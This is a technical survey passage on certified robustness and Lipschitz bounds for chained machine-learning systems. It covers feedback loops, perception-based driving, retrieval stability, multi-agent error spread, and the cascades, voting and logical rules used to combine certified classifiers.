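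*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) correctly notes that a Lipschitz bound in one norm implies a bound in every other norm, but the implied bound may be vacuous for image-sized interfaces. Recomputing the gain in the required norm can give a much tighter bound. For example, a stage that doubles every pixel value has a gain of 2 in both norms, but converting its l-infinity gain gives a bound of 776. If conversion is unavoidable, it loosens the bound least where few numbers pass between models, such as a vector of 16 numbers, for which the factor is only 4.

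Differences in scale have a similar effect. If one model outputs pixel values from 0 to 1 and the next expects values from 0 to 255, the rescaling step between them has a gain of 255. A step that divides by a standard deviation of 0.225 has a gain of about 4.4. Leaving such a step out of the product makes the budget too large, so the guarantee may be false.

### When the output returns as input

In many systems, the chain's output affects its next input. For example, a car's camera model estimates the car's position, a controller steers using that estimate, and the steering changes what the camera sees next. If one pass round the loop magnifies a change by a factor of at most L, then T passes magnify it by at most Lᵀ. Over 50 passes, L = 1.1 allows a change to grow 117-fold, while L = 0.9 reduces it to at most about 0.5% of its original size.

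*Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) uses the second case to prove stability. If the loop's Lipschitz constant L is below 1, the system converges to a single equilibrium from any starting point, by the Banach fixed-point theorem. The accumulated error from new disturbances also stays bounded. For example, if each pass adds an error of at most 0.01 and L = 0.9, the total never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1.

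Control engineers often bound the two halves of a loop separately. Suppose the controller has gain a and the machine it controls has gain b, both for whole signals over time, since a machine's response can depend on earlier inputs. An outside disturbance of size d enters at the controller's input. If u is the size of the total signal there, the part that returns after one trip round the loop is at most a·b·u, so

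u ≤ d + a·b·u.

If the loop gain a·b is below 1, rearranging gives

u ≤ d / (1 − a·b).

The small-gain condition requires a loop gain below 1. With a loop gain of 0.8, the loop magnifies the disturbance at most 5 times, and with 0.95 at most 20 times. If the loop gain is 1 or more, the small-gain argument gives no bound, though the system may still be stable.

*Neural-ESO* (2026) derives small-gain inequalities that relate a neural network's Lipschitz constant to how strongly the parts of a control loop affect one another. The inequalities require each part to damp its errors faster than the other part adds to them. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) also allows local Lipschitz constants, with an extra condition ensuring that no permitted disturbance can push the signals out of the region where the constant is valid.

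The gains of a machine and its controller don't show whether feedback opposes a change or reinforces it. Suppose the machine's state at each step is half its previous state plus the controller's output. A constant output of 1 eventually brings the state to 2, so the machine's gain is 2. If the controller outputs −0.9 times the state, the new state is −0.4 times the old one and the loop settles quickly. If it outputs +0.9 times the state, the state grows by a factor of 1.4 at every step. The loop gain is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 in both cases, so a test that uses only the two gains can't distinguish the stable system from the unstable one.

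*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in a model of two spacecraft docking. A neural network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrects the output of a standard linear controller, and the strength of each thruster can vary by up to 5%. The paper bounds the gain from a thrust disturbance to the spacecraft's relative position and velocity over time. The small-gain method gave upper bounds on this gain between 1.79 and 2.10, depending on how it bounded the network's Lipschitz constant. Analysing the network and the spacecraft together gave a bound of 1.15.

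The joint analysis includes every neuron in one large matrix condition, so it becomes impractical for deep networks. In another test, with 50 neurons per layer, it ran out of memory on a 16 GB laptop once the network reached 80 layers. Wang and colleagues therefore developed a method that summarises the network with matrices instead of a single number, which preserves some information about direction and about how the network's input relates to its output. The method gave a bound of 1.23 for the docking problem, close to the joint result, and some versions could handle 5,000 layers. The small-gain method is the special case where the matrices keep only the Lipschitz bound.

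Wang and colleagues also found a limit to this kind of guarantee. Under their conditions, any two runs of the system approach each other when there is no outside disturbance, but the two may keep moving together without settling at a fixed point.

### Driving from camera images

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) applies the small-gain argument to a simulated car that estimates its position from dashboard images. It treats the camera and the perception model as one stage, which takes the car's true state and returns an estimated position. The estimation error is at most R₀ at the states in the training data and grows by at most S for each unit of distance from them.

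Let e be the largest estimation error during a drive and D the car's largest distance from the training states. Then

e ≤ S·D + R₀ and D ≤ c + K·e.

Here c is how far the car would be from the training states if perception were perfect, and K measures how strongly the controller turns estimation errors into deviations from the route. Larger errors take the car further from familiar states, where its errors may be larger still. Combining the inequalities gives

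e ≤ (S·c + R₀) / (1 − S·K),

as long as S·K is below 1. (The bound that Dean and colleagues print leaves out the S in front of c, which makes it too small when S is above 1.)

For example, let S = 0.2, c = 0.5 and R₀ = 0.02. With K = 3, the loop gain is 0.6, the estimation error is at most 0.3, and the car stays within 1.4 of the training states. With K = 4, the loop gain is 0.8, and these limits rise to 0.6 and 2.9. The bound on S must hold throughout the region the car can reach, so a more sensitive controller also needs training data that covers a wider area.

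Dean and colleagues prove that for some linear systems, if K is at least 1/S, some perception error within the slope limit makes the loop unstable. A designer who knows only S therefore cannot safely relax the condition for those systems.

The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, with images of 800 by 600 pixels. One perception model was a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images, and another matched each image to a database of about 200 reference images. Across 200 simulated drives, the controllers designed with the condition kept the car near the training data. Standard controllers that treated perception errors as ordinary noise let the car drift away from that data until perception failed.

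Dean and colleagues can sample densely around each training state because the car's state has only four numbers, while an image at this resolution has 1.44 million. They estimate S from the steepest error growth in these samples and add an allowance for the states between them. The allowance depends on an assumed Lipschitz constant for the error, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption. The guarantee also assumes that the car's state determines the image, which is no longer true if an attacker alters the pixels or puts a sticker on a road sign.

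*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) also reduces each image to a short vector, with an error bound that varies with the robot's state. For a linear system, it computes the exact worst case by adding up the largest effect that each past disturbance and measurement error could have on each safety limit, rather than multiplying gains. For nonlinear systems, it adds an allowance for the error of a linear approximation. The planner can also steer the robot towards places where the camera gives better information. On a physical TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the method had a higher safety rate than the comparison methods. The guarantee holds only if the error bounds, which were calibrated from data, are correct.

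*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that a *perception contract* replaces the perception model with a simpler description that covers every estimate the model could return in a given state. As in assume-guarantee reasoning, safety proofs then rely on the description alone, so they need no gain for the model. Researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove properties such as that a car stays in its lane. Such a proof does not extend to conditions in which the model returns an estimate outside the contract, and a finite set of test images cannot rule out such estimates.

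## When one model passes a label, a document or text to the next

When models pass numbers to one another, a small change to the input can grow at every stage. A label, however, either stays the same or switches to another. If a certificate shows that a small change to the input does not change the first model's label, the next model receives the same label as before.

### Labels stop small changes

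Suppose a classifier reads a photograph of a road sign, a second model turns the label into a target speed, and a third writes a message for the driver. If the label has a certified radius of 0.5, every photograph within 0.5 of the original gets the same label, so the second model receives the same input. The outputs of the second and third models therefore stay the same, and this holds for any number of later stages, however sensitive they are. If the later stages sample at random, the probabilities of their outputs stay the same instead.

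In the formula for the perturbation budget, the classifier has a gain of 0 within its certified radius, so every later term drops out. Koomullil gives an example with seven stages, whose gains are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 and whose margins are 0.12, 50, 3, 0.08, 0.77, 1 and 1. A change can reach only the first two stages, so the budget is the smaller of their margins, 0.12. Koomullil describes such a budget as the tightest single-layer margin, but the tightest margin here is the fourth stage's 0.08, which doesn't count because no change reaches that stage.

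The argument fails if later stages read any input-dependent information besides the label. For example, if a classifier also passes on its confidence, small changes in the input can still affect later stages. Rounding the confidence to two decimal places helps only when the confidence is not close to a rounding boundary. A change from 0.9349 to 0.9351 moves the rounded value from 0.93 to 0.94.

### When several models read the input

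Later models often take the original input as well as the label. Suppose three models all receive the same photograph, along with the labels from any earlier models. Their certified radii for the photograph are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8 in the same norm, and each radius is certified for fixed incoming labels. If the photograph changes by less than 0.3, the first model's label cannot change. The second model then receives the same label and a photograph within its own radius, so its label cannot change either. The same reasoning applies to the third model. The system's certified radius is therefore 0.3, the smallest of the three.

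Ten such models with a radius of 0.3 each still have a joint radius of 0.3, whereas a chain of ten models that pass on numbers, with margins of 0.3 and gains of 2, would have a budget of about 0.0006. Adding models can still reduce the share of inputs that are certified, because the system needs every model's certificate. If each of ten models certifies 90% of inputs at some radius and their failures are independent, only 35% of inputs have all ten certificates.

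Beyond the certified radius, the effect of a change is unlimited. When models pass on numbers and have known gains, an input change slightly over the budget can still move those numbers only a little, but a label that flips from "30 limit" to "80 limit" can alter everything after it. Koomullil mentions a folklore belief that pipelines with strong discrete gates are more stable than long chains of continuous stages. This is true for inputs well inside a class, but an input near the boundary has a tiny radius regardless of the later stages.

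### A router and two models

A router is a classifier that decides which model handles an input. Suppose it sends an image to model A, and this choice has a certified radius of 0.4. If A's label has a certified radius of 0.25, the system's label is fixed within 0.25, the smaller of the two radii. Model B's radius is irrelevant because the router doesn't send any input within that distance to B.

If the router's radius is only 0.1, the system's radius falls to 0.1, although A would tolerate more. Running B as well can recover the difference. If B gives the same label as A with a radius of 0.3, both models keep that label for any change below 0.25, so it no longer matters which one the router picks. When A and B agree, the system's radius is therefore at least

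min(r_A, max(r_router, r_B)).

A router that chooses between models with numeric outputs can make the system's output jump. Let A compute 2x and B compute 2x + 10, and let the router switch from A to B at x = 1. Each model has Lipschitz constant 2, but the system's output jumps from 2 to 12 at the switch, so the system has no finite Lipschitz constant. At x = 0.7, the router's choice stays the same for any change in x smaller than 0.3, so a certifier can use the constant 2 only within that distance.

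### Choosing which documents to pass on

Many systems look up documents before a language model writes an answer, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. An embedding model turns the user's query into a unit vector q. The system takes the dot product of q with a stored unit vector for each document and passes the language model the k documents with the highest dot products.

If rewording the query changes its vector from q to q′, each similarity changes by at most ‖q − q′‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) uses this to show that the gap between two ranked scores changes by at most twice that distance. *PAGR* (2026), a paper on document retrieval, proves that the top k documents stay the same if the gap between the scores ranked k and k + 1 is more than twice the largest change in any score. With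 k = 3 and similarities of 0.84, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.74, that gap is 0.06, so the top three stay the same if the query vector moves by less than 0.03.

In Koomullil's hypothetical example, a synonym moves the query vector by 0.35 when the margin is 0.10. Koomullil concludes that the ranking has changed, but the bound shows only that it could have. A certifier can sometimes get a tighter bound by comparing documents directly, because the score gap between documents with vectors dᵢ and dⱼ changes by at most ‖q − q′‖ · ‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖. If the two documents have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, their vectors are only 0.2 apart, so a score gap of 0.06 cannot reverse unless the query vector moves by more than 0.3. The certifier has to compare every selected document with every rejected one.

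The theorem in *PAGR* covers which documents the system selects, but not their order. In the example, the documents scoring 0.81 and 0.80 could swap places, which would change the text the language model reads. Sorting the selected documents by a fixed identifier prevents this. The language model usually reads the user's query too, so it needs its own certificate for the reworded query even if the documents stay the same. The guarantee also does not cover quality, since, as *PAGR* points out, a systematically biased encoder can be perfectly stable.

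Another option is to return near-ties as well as the top k. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) defines an inflated top-k set and proves that two such sets share at least k items if the scores change by less than a chosen amount. This is useful to a person reading a list of results, but the sets may still differ, so a language model may receive a different input.

### How paraphrases move an embedding

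Koomullil tested real embedding models on 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases of each question and 15 edits that changed its meaning, for example by adding a negation or swapping a name. A panel of three language models checked the results. Koomullil then tested whether every meaning-changing edit moved the embedding further than every paraphrase, and repeated the test with 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens each. The last column shows how often a paraphrase changed the ten documents retrieved.

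| Text | Embedding model | Inequality held | Top ten changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | text-embedding-3-large | 29.7% | 81.2% |
| Short questions | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 19.6% | 84.8% |
| Long paragraphs | text-embedding-3-large | 100% | 62.6% |
| Long paragraphs | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 98.4% | 73.3% |

Koomullil attributes this to the models representing short questions mainly by their wording. A negation changes one or two tokens, while a paraphrase may rebuild the whole sentence. The type of edit also mattered. For short questions with text-embedding-3-large, the inequality held 97% of the time when the paraphrases changed only features such as capitals and punctuation and the other edits swapped names. It held 45% of the time when the paraphrases were heavier and the other edits changed a date, number or similar detail. Koomullil made this breakdown after seeing the overall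 results, so it needs a new test.

Retrieval may be unstable even when the inequality holds. It held for nearly all the long paragraphs, yet most paraphrases still changed the top ten results. The old and new sets overlapped by about 80% on average, so the changes were often small, but any change gives the language model a different input.

The inequality compares two kinds of edit, whereas stable retrieval depends on the gap between document scores. Koomullil's budget has a similar problem. It sets the embedding stage's margin (0.12 in the seven-stage example) to the largest distance that any listed paraphrase moved the embedding, so a less stable encoder would get a larger budget. The margin should come from the similarity gap, which limits how far the embedding can move before the retrieval result changes.

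### What a list of paraphrases leaves out

The largest distance on a list is a proved maximum for the paraphrases on that list, but only a sampled estimate for all others. If ten words in a question each have two synonyms, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions even without changing the word order, compared with 25 on Koomullil's list. As Koomullil notes, adding paraphrases can raise the maximum but never lower it, and an attacker can search for one that nobody listed. The list also depends on the judges correctly deciding that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

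The similarity bound also covers unlisted texts whose embeddings fall within the measured distance, but checking whether a particular text qualifies requires running the encoder on it. Covering all rewordings in advance would require a way to measure how much a text has changed and a bound on how far the encoder's output can move for a given amount of change.

### Text has no agreed distance

Counting changed words is simple but ignores meaning. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by one word, while "Patients can take this medicine without risk" uses different words from the first sentence but means nearly the same thing. Embedding distance is meant to reflect meaning, but it depends on the choice of encoder, and in Koomullil's short questions, a question with a changed meaning was often closer to the original than a paraphrase was.

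Gains measured in words also give poor bounds. The smallest edit is one word, so a budget of 0.5 words allows no edits. If changing one word can make a model write an entirely different 500-word answer, its gain is 500. For two such models in a row, the product of the gains is 250,000, although two 500-word answers can differ by at most 500 words. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) states the product rule as a theorem about pipelines of AI agents, but it assumes that each stage has a known Lipschitz constant and does not test the result on a pipeline.

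Language models add their own discontinuity. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and greedy decoding takes the most probable one. If "approve" has a probability of 50.1% and "reject" 49.9%, a tiny change in the model's internal numbers can reverse the choice. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may change too. A model that describes images using greedy decoding has no finite Lipschitz constant, because when two tokens tie for most probable, an arbitrarily small change to the image can change the text.

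The rule of the smallest radius applies here too. Suppose the description has 200 tokens, and a certifier finds how far the image can change before each token stops being the top-scoring choice, assuming the earlier tokens stay the same. The whole description is guaranteed to stay the same only for image changes within the smallest of the 200 radii. If the top two candidates for any token have nearly equal scores, that radius is tiny. Computing any of the radii also requires a useful Lipschitz bound for the language model. For the larger transformers that Newhouse and colleagues trained, the bounds were vacuous well before the models matched the accuracy of ordinary transformers.

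A developer can make the problem easier by passing on less text. If a fixed rule extracts "approve" or "reject" from the answer and the next stage reads only that word, other differences in wording don't affect that stage.

### Comparing sampled outputs as distributions

Many systems sample each token at random instead of always taking the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. The same input can then produce different texts, but the probability distribution over texts can change smoothly with the input. If the probability of "approve", one of two possible answers, drops from 50.1% to 49.9%, the distribution hardly changes, but greedy decoding would switch to the other answer.

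The Wasserstein distance measures such changes by the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If "yes" and "no" are a distance 1 apart and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. The user still has to choose a distance between individual texts.

Retrieval can also work with distributions. *JKO-RAG* (2026) gives each document a weight and measures how far the weights move after small edits to the query, such as dropping a common word or removing punctuation. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, the mean distance was 0.045, compared with 0.114 for an ordinary top-k method. On TREC-COVID, the distances were 0.075 and 0.076. These averages cover three kinds of edit and do not bound the effect of other edits.

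Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?*, extend the product rule to stages with random outputs. Their paper is about comparing AI agents that write literature reviews, where each stage's output may be a set of papers, an outline or a report. They assume that if a stage's input distribution moves by W, its output distribution moves by at most

L · W + ξ.

The slack ξ allows for jumps, for example when a top-k list changes or a long text no longer fits into a model's context. A stage with a slack of 0.05 has a bound of at least 0.05, however small the input change is.

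Now suppose a team replaces every model in a pipeline with a new version. Let Δₖ be the distance between the old and new pipelines' output distributions after stage k, and let εₖ be the largest distance between the old and new versions' outputs when both receive the same input. The recursion that Rocha and colleagues use for inaccurate models still applies, with slack added:

Δₖ ≤ εₖ + ξₖ + LₖΔₖ₋₁.

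Here Lₖ and ξₖ belong to the new version of stage k. If both pipelines start from the same input, every L is 2, and ε and ξ add up to 0.05 at each stage, the bound after five stages is 1.55, which is vacuous when no distance can exceed 1.

Han and colleagues tested the recursion on artificial four-stage chains because published pipelines do not let an experimenter set the input to a middle stage. After the final stage, the measured distance was 0.685, while the two versions of the bound were 1.465 and 3.378, both above the maximum possible distance of 1. The recursion is a theorem, but the resulting bound is not a certificate here because they estimated its constants from data, using 95th percentiles. After the first stage, the bound held for only 95% of chains.

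The growth with depth disappears under a cruder distance that puts any two different texts a distance 1 apart. Every stage then has a constant of at most 1 and no slack, because we can pair up runs of the two pipelines. Whenever a pair has produced the same text so far, the next stage can use the same random numbers for both and keep them identical. The differences introduced at each stage then only add up, so ten stages with ε = 0.01 give a total of at most 0.1, and the probability of any particular kind of failure rises by at most 10 percentage points. However, ε now counts every change in wording, so two models that express the same answer in different words could have an ε close to 1.

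### Measuring how errors spread between agents

Researchers can measure how errors spread instead of proving gains. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied groups of language-model agents that exchange messages, using three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a vote and a debate. Each system answered the same questions with and without an inserted error. Another language model compared the two runs and scored the differences in each agent's input and output from 0 to 1 for four kinds of error.

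An error inserted into one agent's input reduced final accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When every agent that read the shared input received the error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points.

Yu and colleagues then fitted two matrices for each agent. One predicts how errors in the incoming messages combine in the agent's input, and the other predicts how that input affects its output. To predict an error's effect on the final answer, they multiplied the matrices along each path and added the products, much as AutoLip does with Lipschitz bounds. On new questions, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.83 to 0.85, compared with only 0.36 to 0.58 for a single matrix fitted directly from the inserted error to the final answer.

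The model was much worse at predicting the size of an effect. Its mean absolute error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the direct matrix's 0.25 to 0.26. Across ten subject areas, the mean error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. The scoring model's instructions included details of the inserted error that it was supposed to ignore, so its scoring was not fully blind.

Predictions like these can help a developer decide which agent to repair. They cannot replace certified gains, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because the fitting procedure minimises the average squared error and does not limit the worst case. Suppose an agent ignores an inserted error 99 times out of 100 and repeats it in full once. Its fitted gain would be about 0.01, but a valid upper bound would have to be at least 1. For five such agents in a row, the fitted model predicts an effect of about 10⁻¹⁰,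 but an attacker who finds a message that all five repeat can pass the whole error through the chain. Turning the prediction into a bound would require a limit on the fitted model's error for every possible message.

Agents also make new mistakes that don't come from an inserted error. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, compared a chain of agents with two arrangements that combine several agents' answers at each of twelve steps. The chain was the most stable by their linear measure of how strongly connections amplify a change, and it was the least sensitive to a changed starting value. But it accumulated the most error, averaging 2,094 over 100 trials, compared with 1,241 and 1,184 for the other two. Each agent in the chain added a mistake of its own, while the other arrangements partly averaged such mistakes out. The study covered only three arrangements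 and one model, so the ranking is weak evidence for a general rule.

*Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) measures both effects within single models that reason in several steps. For one small Qwen model, its bound on the accumulated loss was 6 to 9 times the measured value, which is tight by the standards of this field. However, the tests covered at most five steps, and the amplification grew exponentially with the number of steps. Storing the weights at lower precision made the models less sensitive to earlier mistakes. Going from full precision to one bit reduced the amplification by a factor of 5.9 on one graph problem and 1.2 on another. Lower precision also increased the error at each step, so accuracy depended on which effect was larger.

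## Combining certified models by fallback, voting or logical rules

One certified classifier can often certify an input that another cannot, so a developer may want to combine several classifiers for the same task. But with some rules for combining their answers, the system's answer can change within the certified radius even if every model's certificate is true.

### How a cascade breaks its own guarantee

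A cascade tries certified classifiers in a fixed order and returns the first answer that carries a certificate at a chosen radius. If no model certifies the input, the cascade returns the last model's answer without a certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a cascade can issue false certificates even when every model's certifier is sound.

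A counterexample uses a cascade of two models and two nearby inputs, x and x′. At x, the first model has no certificate, so the cascade moves on to the second, which certifies label A. At x′, the first model certifies a different label, B, so the cascade returns B.

For example, let the inputs be points on a line and the chosen radius be 1. Model 1 labels positive numbers B and all others A, while model 2 labels every number A. At x = 0.6, model 1 predicts B but cannot certify it, because its decision boundary is only 0.6 away. Model 2 certifies A, so the cascade reports A as certified. At x′ = 1.2, the input is far enough from model 1's boundary for model 1 to certify B. The two inputs are 0.6 apart, within the chosen radius, yet the cascade certifies different labels for them.

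Both certificates are correct for the individual models, since model 2 predicts A everywhere within distance 1 of x and model 1 predicts B everywhere within distance 1 of x′. The cascade's certificate holds only if the cascade uses the same model throughout the neighbourhood, or if any other model it uses there predicts the same label, and neither condition is guaranteed.

The switch can also go from model 1 to a later model. If model 1 only just certifies x, it may fail to certify a nearby input, and the later model may then give that input a different label.

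A larger radius at the first model prevents this. When an input moves by some distance, the radius from the margin formula shrinks by at most that distance. If model 1 certifies x at radius 2, it still certifies every input within 1 of x, and the cascade never reaches model 2 for these inputs. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022), a theoretical paper on cascades, also requires robustness over a larger neighbourhood than the one it protects. It bounds how often an attack can succeed on inputs drawn from a data distribution. If each new model is robust on at least a fifth of the inputs that earlier models left over, ten models leave at most 11%. This bound is an average over the distribution and does not certify the cascade's answer at any particular input.

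*CopRoute* (2026), a method for choosing which language models to call for a query, also gives an average guarantee. It limits how often the method certifies a set of models in which none succeeds. An attacker who rewrites one query could still make the chosen set fail.

### False certificates in trained ensembles

Mangal and colleagues tested cascades of two to seven networks that Eric Wong and colleagues trained in 2018. Their attack searches the permitted neighbourhood for an input where a different model takes over and gives a different label. The table shows some of the results, with "false certificates" meaning the share of correctly classified and certified inputs for which the attack succeeded.

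| Cascade | Radius | Best single model, certified | Cascade, claimed | False certificates | Cascade accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.1 (l-infinity) | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, small | 0.3 (l-infinity) | 56.21% | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% |
| MNIST, small | 1.58 (l2) | 43.52% | 75.58% | 44.72% | 43.46% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 2/255 (l-infinity) | 52.65% | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% |
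| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 36/255 (l2) | 51.65% | 58.65% | 3.41% | 56.68% |

The fallback models in the first row removed most of the protection that the best model provided alone, even though they appeared to raise certified robust accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack was almost always below the best single model's certified accuracy. Their results show this for only seven of the 15 cascades, all on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, every cascade's accuracy under attack was above that level. The CIFAR-10 cascades may therefore be more robust than their best members, but nobody has proved it, and a stronger attack might reverse the result.

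### Certifying the choice of model

A system can safely choose between models if it also certifies the choice. *Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) combines a certified network with a more accurate uncertified one and adds a mechanism to select between them. As with a certified router, the system's certified radius is the smaller of the selector's radius and the chosen model's radius.

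*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) builds such a system with randomised smoothing. The selector sends an image to the smoothed model if that model's class probabilities have low entropy, meaning they concentrate on a few classes. A vote over noisy copies of the image certifies this choice. If the vote selects the accurate model, the system returns that model's answer with a radius of zero. If the vote is too close to certify, the system returns an answer only when both models agree. Because each result relies on two sampled certificates, each certificate gets half of the permitted failure probability.

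The entropy threshold controls how many images go to the smoothed model. These are the results on ImageNet:

| Entropy threshold | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified robust accuracy at l2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate model only) | 83.4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 39.2% |
| 1 (smoothed model only) | 57.2% | 42.2% |

A threshold of 0.1 preserves most of the accuracy, but the system certifiably sends only 45% of images to the smoothed model, leaving the rest without a guarantee.

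Falling back from one certifier to another is safe when both certify the same model, because their certificates describe the same function. The system can then report the largest radius. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) does this for several smoothing formulas. This adds almost no computation, since every formula uses the same noisy runs. The formulas also share one set of estimated probabilities, so taking the largest radius does not increase the failure probability.

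### Counting certified votes

Voting avoids the cascade's problem because every model votes on every input. Suppose three certified classifiers have one vote each. The system can certify label A at a chosen radius whenever at least two of them certify A at that radius. Those two will predict A everywhere within the radius, so A wins by at least two to one whatever the third predicts.

Mangal and colleagues prove the general rule, which also allows unequal weights. The vote for A is certified if

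certified votes for A > all uncertified votes + certified votes for B

for every rival B. In the worst case, every uncertified model switches to the same rival, while the certified ones cannot move. A label can pass this test without a majority. Among seven models with equal votes, three certified votes for A are enough if the other four are certified and split evenly between B and C.

The voting rule uses only each model's label and certificate, so the models can come from different suppliers and use different certification methods, as long as all the radii use the same norm. If three models all predict A with radii of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the vote has a radius of 0.3, the second largest. If all three predictions had to stay the same, the radius would be only 0.1.

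Voting improves on the best single model when the models certify different inputs but overlap enough to form majorities. Mangal and colleagues give an example with 100 inputs and three models, each correct and certified on 50. If exactly two models cover each of 75 inputs, the vote has a certified robust accuracy of 75%. That is the maximum, because there are 150 correct certificates in total and each certified vote needs two. If all three models cover the same 50 inputs, voting gains nothing. If the models succeed independently, voting raises certified robust accuracy from 60% to 65%, but lowers it from 40% to 35%.

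In experiments by Mangal and colleagues, voting never beat the best single model. Wong and colleagues had trained each later network only on inputs that the earlier ones could not certify, so the networks had little overlap in the inputs they could certify. With equal votes, one MNIST ensemble had a certified robust accuracy of 0.01%, while its best member had 95.54%. When Mangal and colleagues learned the weights from data, the first network usually received more than 99% of the vote. They also trained three networks on the full dataset from different random starting points, but the networks were too similar for voting to help.

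Votes can also protect against changes to the training data. Suppose a developer divides the training set into five separate parts and trains one model on each. Four models answer A and one answers B. An attacker would have to alter at least 3, 5, 8 and 10 training labels, respectively, to change the four votes for A. To change the result to B, the attacker must switch two of these votes to B, which requires at least 3 + 5 = 8 altered labels. These minimums can be added because each altered label affects only one model, whereas a change to an input reaches every model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) solves a knapsack problem to find which vote changes would change the result with the fewest altered labels.

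### Smoothing the whole ensemble

A certifier with access to all the models can treat the ensemble as a single classifier and apply randomised smoothing to it. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, explain that ensembles suit this method because averaging several models makes their joint output vary less under noise.

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, smoothed ensembles of five differently trained networks. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, their best ensemble had a certified robust accuracy of 25% at radius 1, compared with 20% for an earlier ensemble method and 15% for a single smoothed network. The ensembles took about five times as long to run as one network.

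The usual radius formula applies only if all five networks receive the same noisy copy of the input. If each received its own copy, the rule for repeated reads would divide the radius by √5 for the same vote.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses a looser formula for majority votes than the standard one. When σ = 0.5 and the top two classes have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it gives a certified radius of 0.90 instead of 1.16.

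### Turning probability intervals into a conclusion

Models can also perform different tasks on the same input, with logical rules to combine their outputs. For example, a car might brake if either of two detectors reports an obstacle. If both report an obstacle, with radii of 0.5 and 0.2, the decision to brake has a radius of 0.5, because one certified report is enough. If both report a clear road with the same radii, the decision not to brake has a radius of 0.2.

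*End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to probabilities. In a sensing-reasoning pipeline, each classifier, or sensor, gives the probability of one statement, and a reasoning stage combines these into the probability of a conclusion. Certification first finds an interval for each sensor's probability, then computes the range these intervals allow for the conclusion's probability. If the whole range lies on one side of 0.5, the conclusion cannot change.

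For smoothed sensors, the intervals come from randomised smoothing's bounds on how much a probability can change. Suppose a cat sensor gives 0.40 and an animal sensor gives 0.04 for the same image. If the image changes by at most σ in l2 distance, the first probability can range from 0.11 to 0.77 and the second from 0.003 to 0.23. The cat sensor alone cannot certify "not a cat", because its interval contains 0.5.

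Now add the rule that every cat is an animal. Removing the impossible case of a cat that is not an animal, and rescaling the remaining probabilities, gives

P(cat) = c·a / (1 − c + c·a),

where c and a are the sensors' probabilities. The result rises with both, so its maximum is at c = 0.77 and a = 0.23, where it is about 0.43. "Not a cat" is now certified, because an attacker would also have to make the animal sensor much more confident.

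Larger sets of rules are harder to analyse. Yang and colleagues use Markov logic networks, which give each rule a weight instead of treating it as absolute. The probability of a conclusion is the total weight of the cases where it is true, divided by the total weight of all cases. Bounding these two totals separately lets the same sensor take different values in each, so Yang and colleagues add multipliers that penalise such differences. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so the certifier can search for a tight one. Checking robustness exactly is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

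For rules arranged as a binary tree, they give bounds that are exact for the given sensor intervals. (Their printed recipe for computing these bounds can mistake a saddle point for a minimum or maximum and so produce false certificates. Checking the ends of the intervals gives the correct answer.)

They tested the approach on photographs of 18 kinds of primate. Twenty-five sensors recognised the animals and broader groups such as apes, and the rules described which groups contain or exclude one another. The table shows certified robust accuracy with σ = 0.25:

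| l2 length of change | Sensors attacked | With rules | Single model without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 85.0% | 53.1% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 60.3% | 52.4% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 76.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 34.2% | 20.0% |

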